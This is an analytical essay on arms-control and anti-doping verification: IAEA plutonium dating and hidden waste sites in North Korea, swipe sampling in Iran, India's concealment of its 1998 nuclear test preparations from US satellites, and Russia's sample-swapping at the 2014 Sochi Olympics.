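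North Korean officials said that the plant had run only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, and had extracted about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history, puts the amount at less than 100 grams, and later accounts often give 90. Hans Blix called it only "a small quantity" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). Any of these amounts is too small for a bomb. North Korea also disclosed that its scientists had separated a few grams in the 1970s from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

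### How a laboratory dates a speck of plutonium

Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant to collect traces of material for a laboratory to analyse. The most revealing of these swipe samples came from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium.

The dating method relies on plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes americium, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none. After t years, a fraction 2^(−t/14) of the plutonium-241 is left and the rest has become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 gives a ratio of 2^(t/14) − 1. Americium-241 also decays, but so slowly that it hardly affects the ratio. The table shows the expected ratios in samples from mid-1992.

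| Date of separation | Age in mid-1992 | Americium-241 as a share of remaining plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 1 year | 5% |
| Mid-1990 | 2 years | 10% |
| Mid-1989 | 3 years | 16% |
| Mid-1975 | 17 years | about 130% |

The IAEA's analyses pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A single campaign in 1990 could not have produced all three dates, because it would have removed the americium from all the plutonium at about the same time, and every sample should have shown a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 near 10%.

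The most likely errors in this method make plutonium look older than it is. If the chemists did not remove all the americium, or if older plutonium contaminated the glove box, a sample from 1990 might seem to date from 1989. Neither error would make it seem to date from 1991, so a 1991 date means that someone must have purified plutonium again that year. It could have been the same plutonium, though, so the dates are evidence of repeated operations but not necessarily of a larger stock.

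The evidence for a larger stock came from other isotopes. Fuel that spends longer in a reactor builds up a larger share of plutonium-240, and chemical separation doesn't change that share. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same fuel, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same composition as the product, but they didn't. Blix compared the two to mismatched gloves and told the Security Council that there should be two more gloves somewhere, one being waste that North Korea had not shown the inspectors and the other plutonium that it had not declared. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium.

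### North Korea's explanation

North Korean officials replied that waste from the 1975 separation had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had not properly allowed for differences in irradiation within the fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials believed that North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor, if true, could explain a few of the discrepancies.

The glove-box results were much harder to explain. Old waste in a storage tank has no obvious route into the cabinets at the clean end of the process, and North Korean officials had told Blix that they built the plant after the 1970s experiment. Even if some of the 1975 plutonium had got in, it could only have made the 1990 plutonium look older, which would not explain the 1991 date. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its account.

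### Did North Korea misjudge the inspectors?

The best evidence that North Korean officials did not expect this analysis is the declaration itself. If they had known that a laboratory could date a trace of plutonium, they would have given up almost nothing by declaring three small campaigns instead of one, and the dates would have matched. The plant's technicians seem to have been unprepared as well. Albright reports that when inspectors asked for samples of the most radioactive waste, the technicians had to improvise a way to reach it, and that, according to North Korean officials, some of them received excessive doses of radiation.

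North Korea may have relied on the IAEA's past performance. A state that had studied the agency's inspections before 1991 would have expected inspectors to check only declared material. But the agency had strengthened its methods after its failure in Iraq, and Blix gave those methods part of the credit for the findings in North Korea. A verifier's record can mislead an evader when the verifier adopts a new technique, just as it can mislead a treaty partner when a state commits a new kind of violation.

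This is an inference, because nobody has captured North Korea's files as coalition forces captured Iraq's. Its leaders may have expected some discrepancies and decided that refusing to allow sampling would look worse. They also seem to have understood that nuclear waste could expose them, since they took steps to hide it.

### The two hidden waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium are easy to conceal because they take up no more room than a fist. Separating the plutonium leaves waste that is much harder to hide, about 200 cubic metres per kilogram by Blix's estimate. At that rate, the plutonium North Korea declared would have left less than 20 cubic metres of waste, and 10 kilograms would have left about 2,000.

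In September 1992, two IAEA officials accepted a North Korean invitation to see undeclared sites and visited a building about 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant. They saw one storey, with some military equipment and nothing nuclear, and carried nothing that could detect a hidden basement. The agency later obtained American satellite photographs taken at several stages of the building's construction. These showed a lower storey, which the visitors could not see because earth covered its sides. Albright adds that two trenches had connected the building to the plant, possibly for pipes.

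The photographs also showed an outdoor site whose layout of round and square holes in concrete resembled waste stores at other Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one inspectors knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later photographs showed the site covered with earth, trees and shrubs, and the road to it gone. The nearby waste store that North Korea had declared was new and barely used.

Accounts differ on when North Korea hid the outdoor site. An American official told Albright that North Korea camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began, but Blix said that it covered and landscaped the outdoor one in the autumn of 1992. If Blix is right, North Korea was probably reacting to the inspectors' questions, which had started that summer. In either case the camouflage came too late, because the United States had already photographed the sites.

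### The request for a special inspection

On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, which would have let it visit both sites and take samples. It had never before requested one for a site that a state had not declared. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, that the agency was using intelligence fabricated by the United States, and that opening one military site would lead to demands to open another.

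The last objection had some force, because North Korea was still in a military confrontation with the country that had supplied the photographs. Saddam Hussein also had security reasons for keeping inspectors out of certain buildings. But the agency's suspicion also rested on samples that its own inspectors had taken with North Korea's permission. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first discrepancies, which came from those samples, to July 1992. The photographs only suggested where to look for the missing waste. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for the accusation that China tested a weapon in 2020.

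The agency's Board of Governors saw the photographs in a closed session and, on 25 February, called access to the sites "essential and urgent". On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its decision to leave the treaty in June.

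### What the samples could not establish

A speck of plutonium has the same isotope ratios as the kilogram it came from, so a laboratory can date a trace of dust but can't determine from it how much plutonium passed through the glove box. In January 1993, the agency told North Korea that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium in the country, whether "grams or kilograms".

Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have secretly reprocessed more fuel from its research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most, or it might have removed more rods from the larger Yongbyon reactor, which might have yielded several kilograms. Albright combined the inspectors' findings with information from intelligence agencies and estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that such estimates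 might be too high because no analyst wanted to underestimate.

The reactor's fuel offered another way to estimate the quantity. North Korea insisted that almost all of the original 1986 fuel was still in the reactor. When North Korea unloaded the fuel in 1994, the agency wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions and measure how long they had been in the reactor. Any rods that North Korea had put in later to replace secretly removed fuel would show less irradiation than original rods from similar positions.

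North Korea had told the agency that unloading the fuel would take two months. It began in May without the measures the agency had requested, used a faster machine than Western intelligence knew about, and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods afterwards in the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell which part of the reactor each rod had come from. On 2 June the agency declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

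By then North Korea had had nearly two years to learn what the agency's laboratories could do, and in 1993 the agency had sent it a list of the main discrepancies. It is reasonable to suspect that North Korea unloaded the reactor in this way to destroy the evidence, although it also gained a bargaining position with the United States. In October 1994, an agreement between the two countries froze the programme but put off inspection of the waste sites for at least five years. Thirty years after the first inspections, the IAEA (2022) reported that it still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

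### Iran and the Kalaye Electric workshop

By 2003, states expected inspectors to take swipe samples. That February, Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric Company, which had a workshop in Tehran, had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium gas. It denied that anyone had tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors first visited the workshop in March, but Iran did not let them take samples there until August.

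The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003) notes "considerable modification of the premises" since March. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The agency warned that the changes might make its samples less accurate.

The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The agency presented the results to Iran on 16 September. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of gas that Iran had previously said might have leaked from faulty valves.

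The particles were probably not the only reason for the confession. The IAEA's November 2003 report under the same title shows that Iran also faced an end-of-October deadline from the Board. The agency's centrifuge experts had already concluded that Iran could not have developed its machines without testing them with gas. Sampling contributed more to an earlier admission. Iran had denied ever making uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in preparing uranium for enrichment, until a July 2003 analysis of waste found the compound, made from depleted uranium. Iran acknowledged the experiments in August.

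The highly enriched particles at Kalaye looked like the most serious discovery, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because a swipe can establish that material was in a room without establishing who made it. Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* reports that particles from one room were enriched to 36%, while Iran claimed never to have gone above 1.2%. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. In August 2005 diplomats told AFP (2005) the agency had concluded that highly enriched particles found in Iran did come from imported equipment. Early the next year the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. So Iran had lied about the tests but was apparently telling the truth about much of the contamination.

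Iran went further at Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, which it bulldozed before inspectors could visit. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, reports that the agency instead sampled vacuum equipment that had once been there and found particles enriched to 36% and 54%, which Iran again blamed on the supplier.

In 2019 and 2020 the agency visited three more locations that Iran had not declared, as part of an investigation into Iran's nuclear work before 2003. Samples from all three indicated processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. If the uranium dates from that period, traces survived for at least 16 years. The Media Line's *Iran Blames ‘Sabotage’ for Uranium Traces* reports that in June 2025, after the agency criticised Iran for failing to give credible answers, Iran suggested that sabotage had caused the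 contamination.

The advantage of surprise seems to have been short-lived. North Korea let inspectors take swipe samples inside its glove boxes in 1992, but in 2003 Iran delayed sampling for months and altered the building first. Swipe sampling kept working after states knew about it because removing every particle from a workshop is difficult. States can still dispute where the particles came from, as Iran did, or prevent the measurements that would reveal the quantity of nuclear material, as North Korea did.

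Nobody knows how often cleaning succeeds, because the known cases are all ones in which inspectors found something.

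## India's 1998 nuclear tests and the satellites that missed the preparations

India broke no treaty when it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. It had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1996 it had voted against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty at the United Nations. It hid its preparations from American intelligence agencies, which wanted enough warning for diplomats to stop the tests. The case still matters for verification because the same agencies would help police a test ban. Gertz (1998) reported in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* that the failure made American officials more worried about detecting violations of the test ban treaty, which the Senate was then considering.

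### The detection of 1995

In late 1995 American satellites photographed unusual activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. In declassified messages published by Burr (2013), analysts followed changes in the cables that might connect a buried device to measuring instruments, a mound of earth that could fill the shaft, and the movement of trucks and people. On 15 December one analyst called the picture "clear as mud", since the cables looked different from before, but perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

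The analysts were right that India was preparing a test. In an excerpt from his biography of Narasimha Rao, then India's prime minister, published by Scroll.in, Vinay Sitapati finds overwhelming evidence that Rao started a 30-day countdown in late November 1995, with the test due on 19 December. It was harder to judge from photographs whether Rao would go through with it. American officials had "no direct evidence he has made a decision to test", according to an American document quoted by the Deccan Herald. Rao called the test off after American protests.

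This was the best result in a mixed record. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) reconstructs the occasions when India tested or nearly did.

| Date | What happened in India | What the United States knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | First nuclear explosion | No warning |
| 1982 or 1983 | Indira Gandhi approved a test, then changed her mind within a day | Apparently nothing |
| Late 1995 | Rao prepared a test | Satellites showed the preparations |
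| Spring 1996 | Scientists put at least one device in a shaft | Activity had increased, but analysts missed the device |
| October 1997 | Scientists reportedly prepared devices and awaited permission | Unclear when it found out |
| May 1998 | Five announced tests | No warning |

Sitapati discusses the journalist Shekhar Gupta's theory that Rao wanted the Americans to notice the test preparations in 1995, so that he could display India's capability while his scientists finished a hydrogen bomb. If so, the satellites photographed something India wanted them to see, and their success is little evidence of how well they could find something hidden. The theory would explain why Rao again considered testing in the spring of 1996, but Gupta offers it as speculation.

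### What the Americans showed India

On 10 December 1995 the State Department's *Arrange Wisner-Varma Meeting on Testing Issue* (1995) instructed the embassy in New Delhi to set up an urgent meeting between the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, and Rao's principal secretary, Amar Nath Varma. Accounts agree that Wisner showed Varma satellite imagery, but differ on how much. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later said Washington had authorised Wisner to show "one of the photographs", according to Rediff's *US had asked India not to carry out N-test in 1995* (2006). In Sitapati's account Wisner brought several. Varma claimed to know nothing about the matter and asked to keep the photographs so that scientists could look at them, but Wisner refused.

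Indian officials had other clues. On 15 December *The New York Times* reported that spy satellites had recorded activity at Pokhran. President Clinton telephoned Rao a few days later and asked what "our cameras" had picked up. Rao replied that it was routine maintenance.

India could infer from the meeting that American satellites were photographing Pokhran in useful detail and that someone was examining the pictures closely. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, goes further, arguing that the meeting gave India an excellent understanding of the signs by which analysts recognised a coming test. That is harder to establish, because Varma was a civil servant who saw the imagery briefly, and neither Burr nor Sitapati reports that Wisner explained which details had given the preparations away. Rao had also known beforehand that satellites passed over the site. Best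 (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, says only that the protest may have given India some insight into American capabilities, which seems about right.

### How India hid the preparations in 1998

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998, having promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Fair dates the decision to test to 8 April. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee shared it with only a small group, and some senior ministers did not know.

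According to *Games bomb makers played to keep the tests a top secret*, which draws on the recollections of K. Santhanam, a participant, 100 to 120 scientists and nearly 1,000 army engineers went to Pokhran. The scientists used code names and wore army fatigues so that in a photograph they would look like soldiers maintaining the range. Clark adds that they travelled in small groups under false identities. Crews worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn, so that pictures from successive days would show the same scene. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Cables had puzzled the analysts in 1995, so hiding them fits Clark's argument about what India had learned, although any engineer worried about satellites might have thought of it.

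The scientists also timed their work for gaps in satellite coverage, according to Fair. A photographic satellite follows a predictable orbit, so a state can work out when it will be overhead, whereas an inspector can visit on a random day. It also helped that Pokhran had been busy for years, so a little extra movement did not stand out.

Indian diplomacy gave analysts another reason not to expect a test. On 14 April, six days after the decision to test, Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, met Vajpayee in New Delhi and asked for restraint. Vajpayee told him not to worry and described a planned strategic review. American officials later told Fair that the BJP government had deliberately misled them. Vajpayee plainly did mislead them, but so few people knew of the plan that some of the Indians who offered reassurance may have believed it.

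Clark also repeats a story that India staged preparations for a missile test on its east coast to draw the satellites away from Pokhran. His source for the staging is an Indian newspaper report from May 1998. Admiral David Jeremiah was in a much better position to know, having led the official inquiry with the full cooperation of the intelligence agencies, and he said he would not give the story much credence.

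### The Jeremiah review

India set off three nearly simultaneous explosions on 11 May and announced them the same day. *A Major Intelligence Failure* (Pike, 1998) reports that the American national security adviser still had no independent confirmation that afternoon. Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet gave Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The full report stayed secret, but Jeremiah described its main findings to reporters on 2 June. When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said the two were "about equal."

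The agencies certainly had too few people looking. Jeremiah said that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. His team put ten analysts and three assistants on it for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might have been going on, so India's concealment had left traces. But the ten analysts already knew where and when India had tested. Similar activity at Pokhran throughout the 1990s had not led to a test.

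Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* reports that the only analyst assigned noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions and was waiting for someone to review his findings when India announced the tests. If this is true, the satellites had photographed the evidence and the agencies were too slow to use it, though six hours would have left diplomats little time to act. Jeremiah complained more broadly that the United States collected far more imagery than its analysts could examine. The problem dated back to India's 1974 test, which had also surprised the United States. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, published documents from the inquiry into that failure, which blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. A follow-up memo of January 1975 recommended making sure that interpreters examined the imagery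 that analysts had requested.

The assumption that India would not test probably did the most damage, because it helps explain why so few people were looking. On 13 April, five days after the decision, a CIA paper on the new government barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. Jeremiah found that officials had expected the BJP to behave like a Western party that drops its promises once in power. According to Burr, specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had earlier contributed to this assumption by rating India's nuclear capability so low that they thought its own scientists would be reluctant to test. Officials Fair interviewed in 1999 said many in Washington had believed that sanctions and the promise of better relations were already holding India back, and they cited the success of 1995 as a reason for that confidence. But one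 Defense Department official recalled that the American ambassador in New Delhi, Richard Celeste, had warned that India might test within about a year.

Concealment does much more harm when analysts already think a test unlikely. The table below illustrates this with made-up numbers. In it, suspicious activity appears in photographs before 80% of tests. Similar activity appears in 5% of ordinary months if India is careless, and in 40% if India makes its preparations look like routine maintenance. Each entry is the probability that an analyst should assign to a test after seeing the activity.

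| Analyst's belief beforehand that India will test that month | Careless preparations | Preparations that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 4% |
| 30% | 87% | 46% |

Even if India hid its work well, an analyst who took the BJP's promise seriously would have had good reason to ask for more satellite images and more staff. One who thought a test very unlikely would have turned to other countries. Pike argued at the time that the agencies should have expected concealment and allowed for it in their judgement.

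India's improved methods were only one reason the 1995 detection was a poor guide to 1998. In 1995 American surveillance of Pokhran was intense, and analysts exchanged messages about each change in the cables. By 1998 coverage was regular but not constant, and the agencies had assigned a single analyst to the site. Richelson suggests that India's restraint in 1995 may also have helped convince analysts that it would hold back again.

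### What seismic stations recorded

Many seismic stations detected the explosions of 11 May, but the size of the blasts remained in dispute. According to Burr, India claimed a combined yield of slightly over 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15.

On 13 May India announced two more tests, but seismic systems abroad detected neither. India was not hiding them, and the most likely reason they were missed is that the explosions were too small for stations at that distance. A state secretly testing explosions of the same size might not need a cavity to muffle them. Without a signal, foreign seismologists also could not use their own recordings to check India's claim.

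### The price of showing the evidence

By confronting India in 1995, the United States probably stopped one test and made the next one harder to detect. Rao's government would have learned from any protest about Pokhran that its preparations were visible, even if Wisner had not shown the photographs. It learned from the newspaper story that satellites had detected them, and the photographs added detail.

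Jeremiah accepted that the United States had "probably" suffered a little from the disclosures, but he defended them. He argued that intelligence is valuable because governments can use it, and that this use had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996. Disclosure also makes denial more awkward. Varma could say that he knew nothing about test preparations, but not that the Americans had no evidence.

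It is uncertain how much the photographs achieved, because Rao had other reasons to stop. American officials thought at the time that he feared sanctions and wanted history to remember him for his economic reforms. Gupta, in ThePrint's *Why Narasimha Rao decided not to conduct tests in 1995*, also believes that Rao expected vicious sanctions. The delay lasted about 29 months, long enough for negotiators to finish the test-ban treaty without an Indian test during the talks. But India's scientists used the time too. A member of the country's secret nuclear committee told Sitapati that a hydrogen bomb was not ready until about March 1996.

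A government that uses a detection in this way needs another means of catching the next attempt. Jeremiah advised assuming that the other side now knows some of the signs, looking for different ones, and not showing everything. The United States had few other sources in India. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) relays a *New York Times* report that the CIA had failed to recruit any spies with information on India's nuclear intentions, and that India had recently expelled the agency's deputy station chief after a botched attempt to recruit its head of counter-intelligence. Washington kept relying mainly on satellite photographs, the one source it had shown to India.

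The loss of warning may have mattered less in 1998 than it would under a treaty. Jeremiah personally believed that no amount of notice would have let the United States talk Vajpayee out of testing, and several officials told Fair the same. Warning might still have helped with Pakistan, which tested 17 days after India. Fair found that Washington had no plan ready to dissuade it. India also wanted the world to know about its tests once they were over, so it had to keep the secret for only about a month. A state that breaks a test ban would want to keep its secret permanently, and if an earlier disclosure had taught it how, the verifier might never learn that the disclosure had helped hide a violation.

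## Russian doping at the 2014 Winter Olympics

Drug testing has lower stakes than arms control, but in this case a Russian government ministry and security service set out to defeat an international verifier, with help from people who ran part of it. The officials who ran the doping programme could ask the director of the laboratory that tested their athletes what it could detect, while Indian officials could only guess how much American analysts saw at Pokhran.

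The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for drug testing in international sport and accredits the laboratories that do it. An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory screens the A sample and runs a second analysis if it finds a banned substance. The B bottle stays sealed unless the athlete disputes the result.

In May 2016, *The New York Times* published allegations by Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the accredited laboratory in Moscow, that he had helped Russian athletes cheat at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and his first report came out that July. According to WADA's *The Independent Person Reports* (2018), he found that the Moscow laboratory had protected doped athletes, the Sochi laboratory had swapped their samples, and the Ministry of Sport had directed the work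 with help from the Federal Security Service (FSB). In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, published that December, McLaren (2016) concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it.

### A laboratory that found drugs and hid them

Accreditation mainly tests technical skill. WADA sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows and checks whether they find the right substances. Rodchenkov's staff were good chemists. In 2012 he and a colleague published a way to detect certain steroids long after an athlete had taken them, and the heads of other accredited laboratories considered it a significant advance. But WADA's test samples did not come from Russian medal hopefuls, so nobody in Moscow had a reason to falsify those results. Passing the tests therefore showed that the laboratory could detect drugs, but not that it would report them when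 Russian athletes had taken them.

From late 2011 until 2015, laboratory staff told the Ministry of Sport whenever a screen suggested that a Russian athlete had taken a banned substance. An official replied "save" or "quarantine". "Save" meant that the laboratory should report the sample as negative in WADA's database. McLaren found records of more than 500 positive screens that the laboratory had reported as negative. At a student games in Kazan in July 2013, a list of suspicious samples named 32 athletes. Officials replied "save" for all 17 Russians on the list, eight of whom won medals.

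The laboratory's measurements may have been excellent throughout. The falsification happened after the laboratory measured the samples and before it reported the results, and an accuracy record covers that step only if an independent party rechecks real samples.

### Rehearsing for the test

Every drug test has a detection window, the period after a dose during which the test can still find the drug. Rodchenkov knew what other laboratories could detect, particularly the one in London, and he developed a mixture of steroids with a short window. Before a major competition, his staff tested athletes repeatedly to see whether the traces were fading fast enough, and those who would not be clean in time stayed at home.

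Russian officials could practice evading doping tests on a real verifier's equipment as often as they liked, while a state that wants to hide a nuclear test has no safe way to practice. Russia won 82 medals at the 2012 London Olympics, and no Russian athlete tested positive during the Games.

The rehearsals left evidence at first, because the athletes gave their urine in official numbered bottles that WADA could audit or seize. After the 2012 London Olympics, they used baby bottles and Coke bottles instead.

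### Opening the sealed bottles

The false reports could go undetected only as long as the samples stayed in Moscow. In September 2012 WADA asked the laboratory to send the A and B bottles of 67 samples to Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten of the samples contained drugs. He replaced the urine in eight of the A bottles with clean urine from the same athletes, but had none for the other two. He could not alter the B samples, because nobody in Moscow could yet remove a B bottle's cap without destroying it.

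One of the remaining two athletes, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, tested positive. In December 2012 she wrote to WADA, alleging that A samples had been swapped, and asked it to test all the B samples, but it did not. The Lausanne laboratory destroyed the samples the following March, although WADA had told it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding, but an earlier WADA commission did not accept that explanation.

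This was probably the best chance to expose the scheme before Sochi, because a single B sample containing a drug missing from its A sample would have been very hard to explain. Russian officials learned more from the episode than WADA did. The FSB had been trying to open B bottles since 2011, and this now became urgent. By February 2013 its officers could remove a cap and put it back.

The bottles' manufacturer, Berlinger, said in a statement quoted on a Citizens Commission page that neither it nor an independent Swiss institute had ever managed to open a sealed bottle in testing. But a security service had more time and a stronger motive than those testers.

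A forensic expert hired by McLaren also managed to open and reseal unused Sochi bottles, leaving marks inside the caps that were visible only under a microscope. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *SII Focus 18 July 2016* (2016) reports that McLaren still described the bottles as "tamper evident" and thought people could easily learn to spot a problem. He may be right, but the Sochi bottles had by then been in storage for more than two years.

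In Sochi, officials had a list of 37 protected athletes, whose clean urine they had collected and frozen before the Games. At night a laboratory employee passed these athletes' bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer, who had access to the building by posing as a contractor's employee, took the B bottles away and brought them back open. Rodchenkov and his colleagues then replaced the urine with the athlete's clean urine, adding salt or water where necessary to match the density recorded on the form from the original test.

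From January 2014, WADA also required laboratories to file a steroid profile for every sample. The profile lists the levels of several natural steroids, which stay fairly stable in one person, so replacement urine now had to resemble the athlete's own. Rodchenkov's staff kept a catalogue of clean urine to find matches. At other times they entered false figures or left the profile blank, as they did for eight weightlifters, all of whom McLaren's scientific adviser considered clear positives.

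### What the insider said and what the bottles showed

The account of how the scheme worked comes largely from Rodchenkov. He described the night-time swaps and the FSB's tools, though no witness, including him, told McLaren they had seen a bottle cap removed. He also supplied hard drives containing emails, lists of athletes and thousands of spreadsheets. McLaren's team checked the files' metadata and concluded that they dated from the time of the events.

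The forensic evidence comes from two groups of bottles, one from Sochi and one from Moscow. WADA planned a surprise visit to Moscow in December 2014 after a German television documentary about Russian doping, but the ministry learned of the visit from the inspectors' visa applications. Rodchenkov listed 37 samples that he knew contained drugs, and an FSB team opened bottles five days before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors seized 26 of the samples on his list.

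| Evidence | Sochi Olympic samples | Samples seized in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Marks inside the cap | 96 of 96 bottles | 25 of 26 bottles |
| Salt level impossible in a healthy person | 8 of 96 samples | Samples from 3 athletes |
| DNA that did not fit the athlete | 2 of 12 athletes whom officials had protected at short notice | 8 samples |

These figures come from the detailed chapters of the second report. Its summary gives 44 Sochi bottles instead of 96, and 10 Moscow samples with DNA mismatches "and other inconsistencies" instead of 8.

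The marks are the most common sign of tampering but also the hardest to interpret, because a reader needs to know how often untouched bottles have them too. Rodchenkov said that he had left one of the 26 samples in the Moscow batch unswapped. The expert, who did not know this, found no marks on that bottle. The result supports both men, but one bottle is far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

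Impossible salt levels are much harder to explain innocently, but they appear only when somebody has adjusted the urine clumsily. If all 96 Sochi samples were swapped, the salt test alone missed 92% of the swaps. DNA testing has a similar weakness because most protected athletes had supplied their own clean urine, so their DNA matched, as McLaren expected. The two mismatches in Sochi were samples containing male DNA from women ice hockey players who joined the protected list late. Rodchenkov had worried that there was too little clean urine for such athletes. In Moscow, his staff had only days to prepare and sometimes had to use other people's urine.

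McLaren's team chose most of the bottles from lists supplied by Rodchenkov, the insider, so the laboratory work is better described as a test of his account. McLaren wrote that the forensic evidence "does not depend on verbal testimony". That is true of male DNA in a woman's sample, which is strong evidence of tampering whoever points it out. The experts also confirmed the swapped urine, added salt and opened caps that Rodchenkov had already described.

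Who gave the orders could not be determined from the bottles, so McLaren had to rely on witnesses and documents to establish the roles of the ministry and the FSB. He argued that Rodchenkov was reliable partly because lying would put him at risk of deportation from the United States. This is weaker evidence than the forensic results, because the same risk gave Rodchenkov a reason to be as useful as possible to the investigators. McLaren also wanted to examine more than 300 bottles still in Moscow, but Russia's Investigative Committee did not release them.

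### Testing old samples again

A laboratory that keeps a sample can test it again years later with better methods. The athlete, who can no longer change the sample, then has to beat tests that did not exist on the day of the competition. The new test often looks for a drug's long-term metabolites, which the body makes as it breaks the drug down and which remain in urine after the drug itself has gone. The test can therefore detect a drug taken longer before the sample was collected.

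The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has retested samples from the 2008 Games in Beijing and the 2012 Games in London. Eight of a group of 25 Russians who had competed in London tested positive, mainly for metabolites of turinabol, a steroid once used in East Germany. According to McLaren, the total had reached 11 Russian athletes over two batches by December 2016, and retesting was still under way.

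The Moscow laboratory's own records allow a rough check on the method. Its lists of pre-London rehearsals included 38 athletes who later competed at the Games. One was Yuliya Zaripova, who won gold in the 3,000-metre steeplechase. The laboratory had found high levels of two steroids in her urine a few weeks earlier but reported the sample as negative. The IOC retested her London sample and found turinabol.

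By the time of the second report, the IOC had retested 16 of the 38, and five were positive. The other 11 may have been clean by the time they competed, or the newer tests may still have missed their doping. Three athletes on the lists who passed the London retest failed a retest of their Beijing samples. Retesting therefore catches some doping that the first test missed, but a negative retest does not prove that an athlete was clean.

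North Korea seems to have underestimated what a laboratory could find, but Rodchenkov knew what a retest could find, because he had helped to invent the test for turinabol metabolites. He warned the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, that the team would be in trouble if anyone retested the London samples. Some coaches had kept giving athletes the old steroids instead of his mixture, and he now had no access to the samples.

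The Sochi samples had passed through a laboratory where Rodchenkov could reach them. Once urine has been swapped, a more sensitive drug test can only confirm that the replacement is clean, so investigators have to examine the bottle cap and the urine's salt content and DNA instead. Reanalysis is also impossible if the sample no longer exists. Laboratories had to keep negative samples for only three months, and Rodchenkov had 1,417 older ones destroyed before the inspectors came in December 2014.

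### Proving the scheme and proving each violation

McLaren had no authority to bring cases against athletes and did not assess whether his evidence was enough to convict any of them. The IOC's *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017) concluded that his evidence showed organised manipulation but was not sufficient for individual cases. After further work, the IOC sanctioned 43 Russians who had competed in Sochi. The American Society of International Law notes that all but one appealed.

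On 1 February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the highest court in sport, decided 39 of the appeals. It found insufficient evidence against 28 athletes and restored their Sochi results. It confirmed violations by the other 11 but reduced their life bans to exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. The court's secretary general, Matthieu Reeb, said the decision did "not mean that these 28 athletes are declared innocent", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Olympic doping bans lifted for 28 Russians* (2018).

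The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) explained in April that proof of a general swapping scheme was not enough on its own to convict the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov. The judges had to be "comfortably satisfied" that he had knowingly taken part, a standard that requires stronger evidence for more serious charges. Zubkov's samples contained an impossible amount of salt, but the DNA was his own. The judges inferred that he had given clean urine in advance for somebody to swap in later, and he offered no plausible alternative explanation. For the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov, however, they found that the circumstantial evidence could not make up for the lack of direct evidence against him.

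It can be almost certain that a scheme existed but doubtful whether any particular person knowingly took part. If independent evidence gives a 70% chance that each of 40 athletes knowingly took part, the chance that none of them did is practically zero. But a court that convicted all 40 would on average punish about 12 innocent people.

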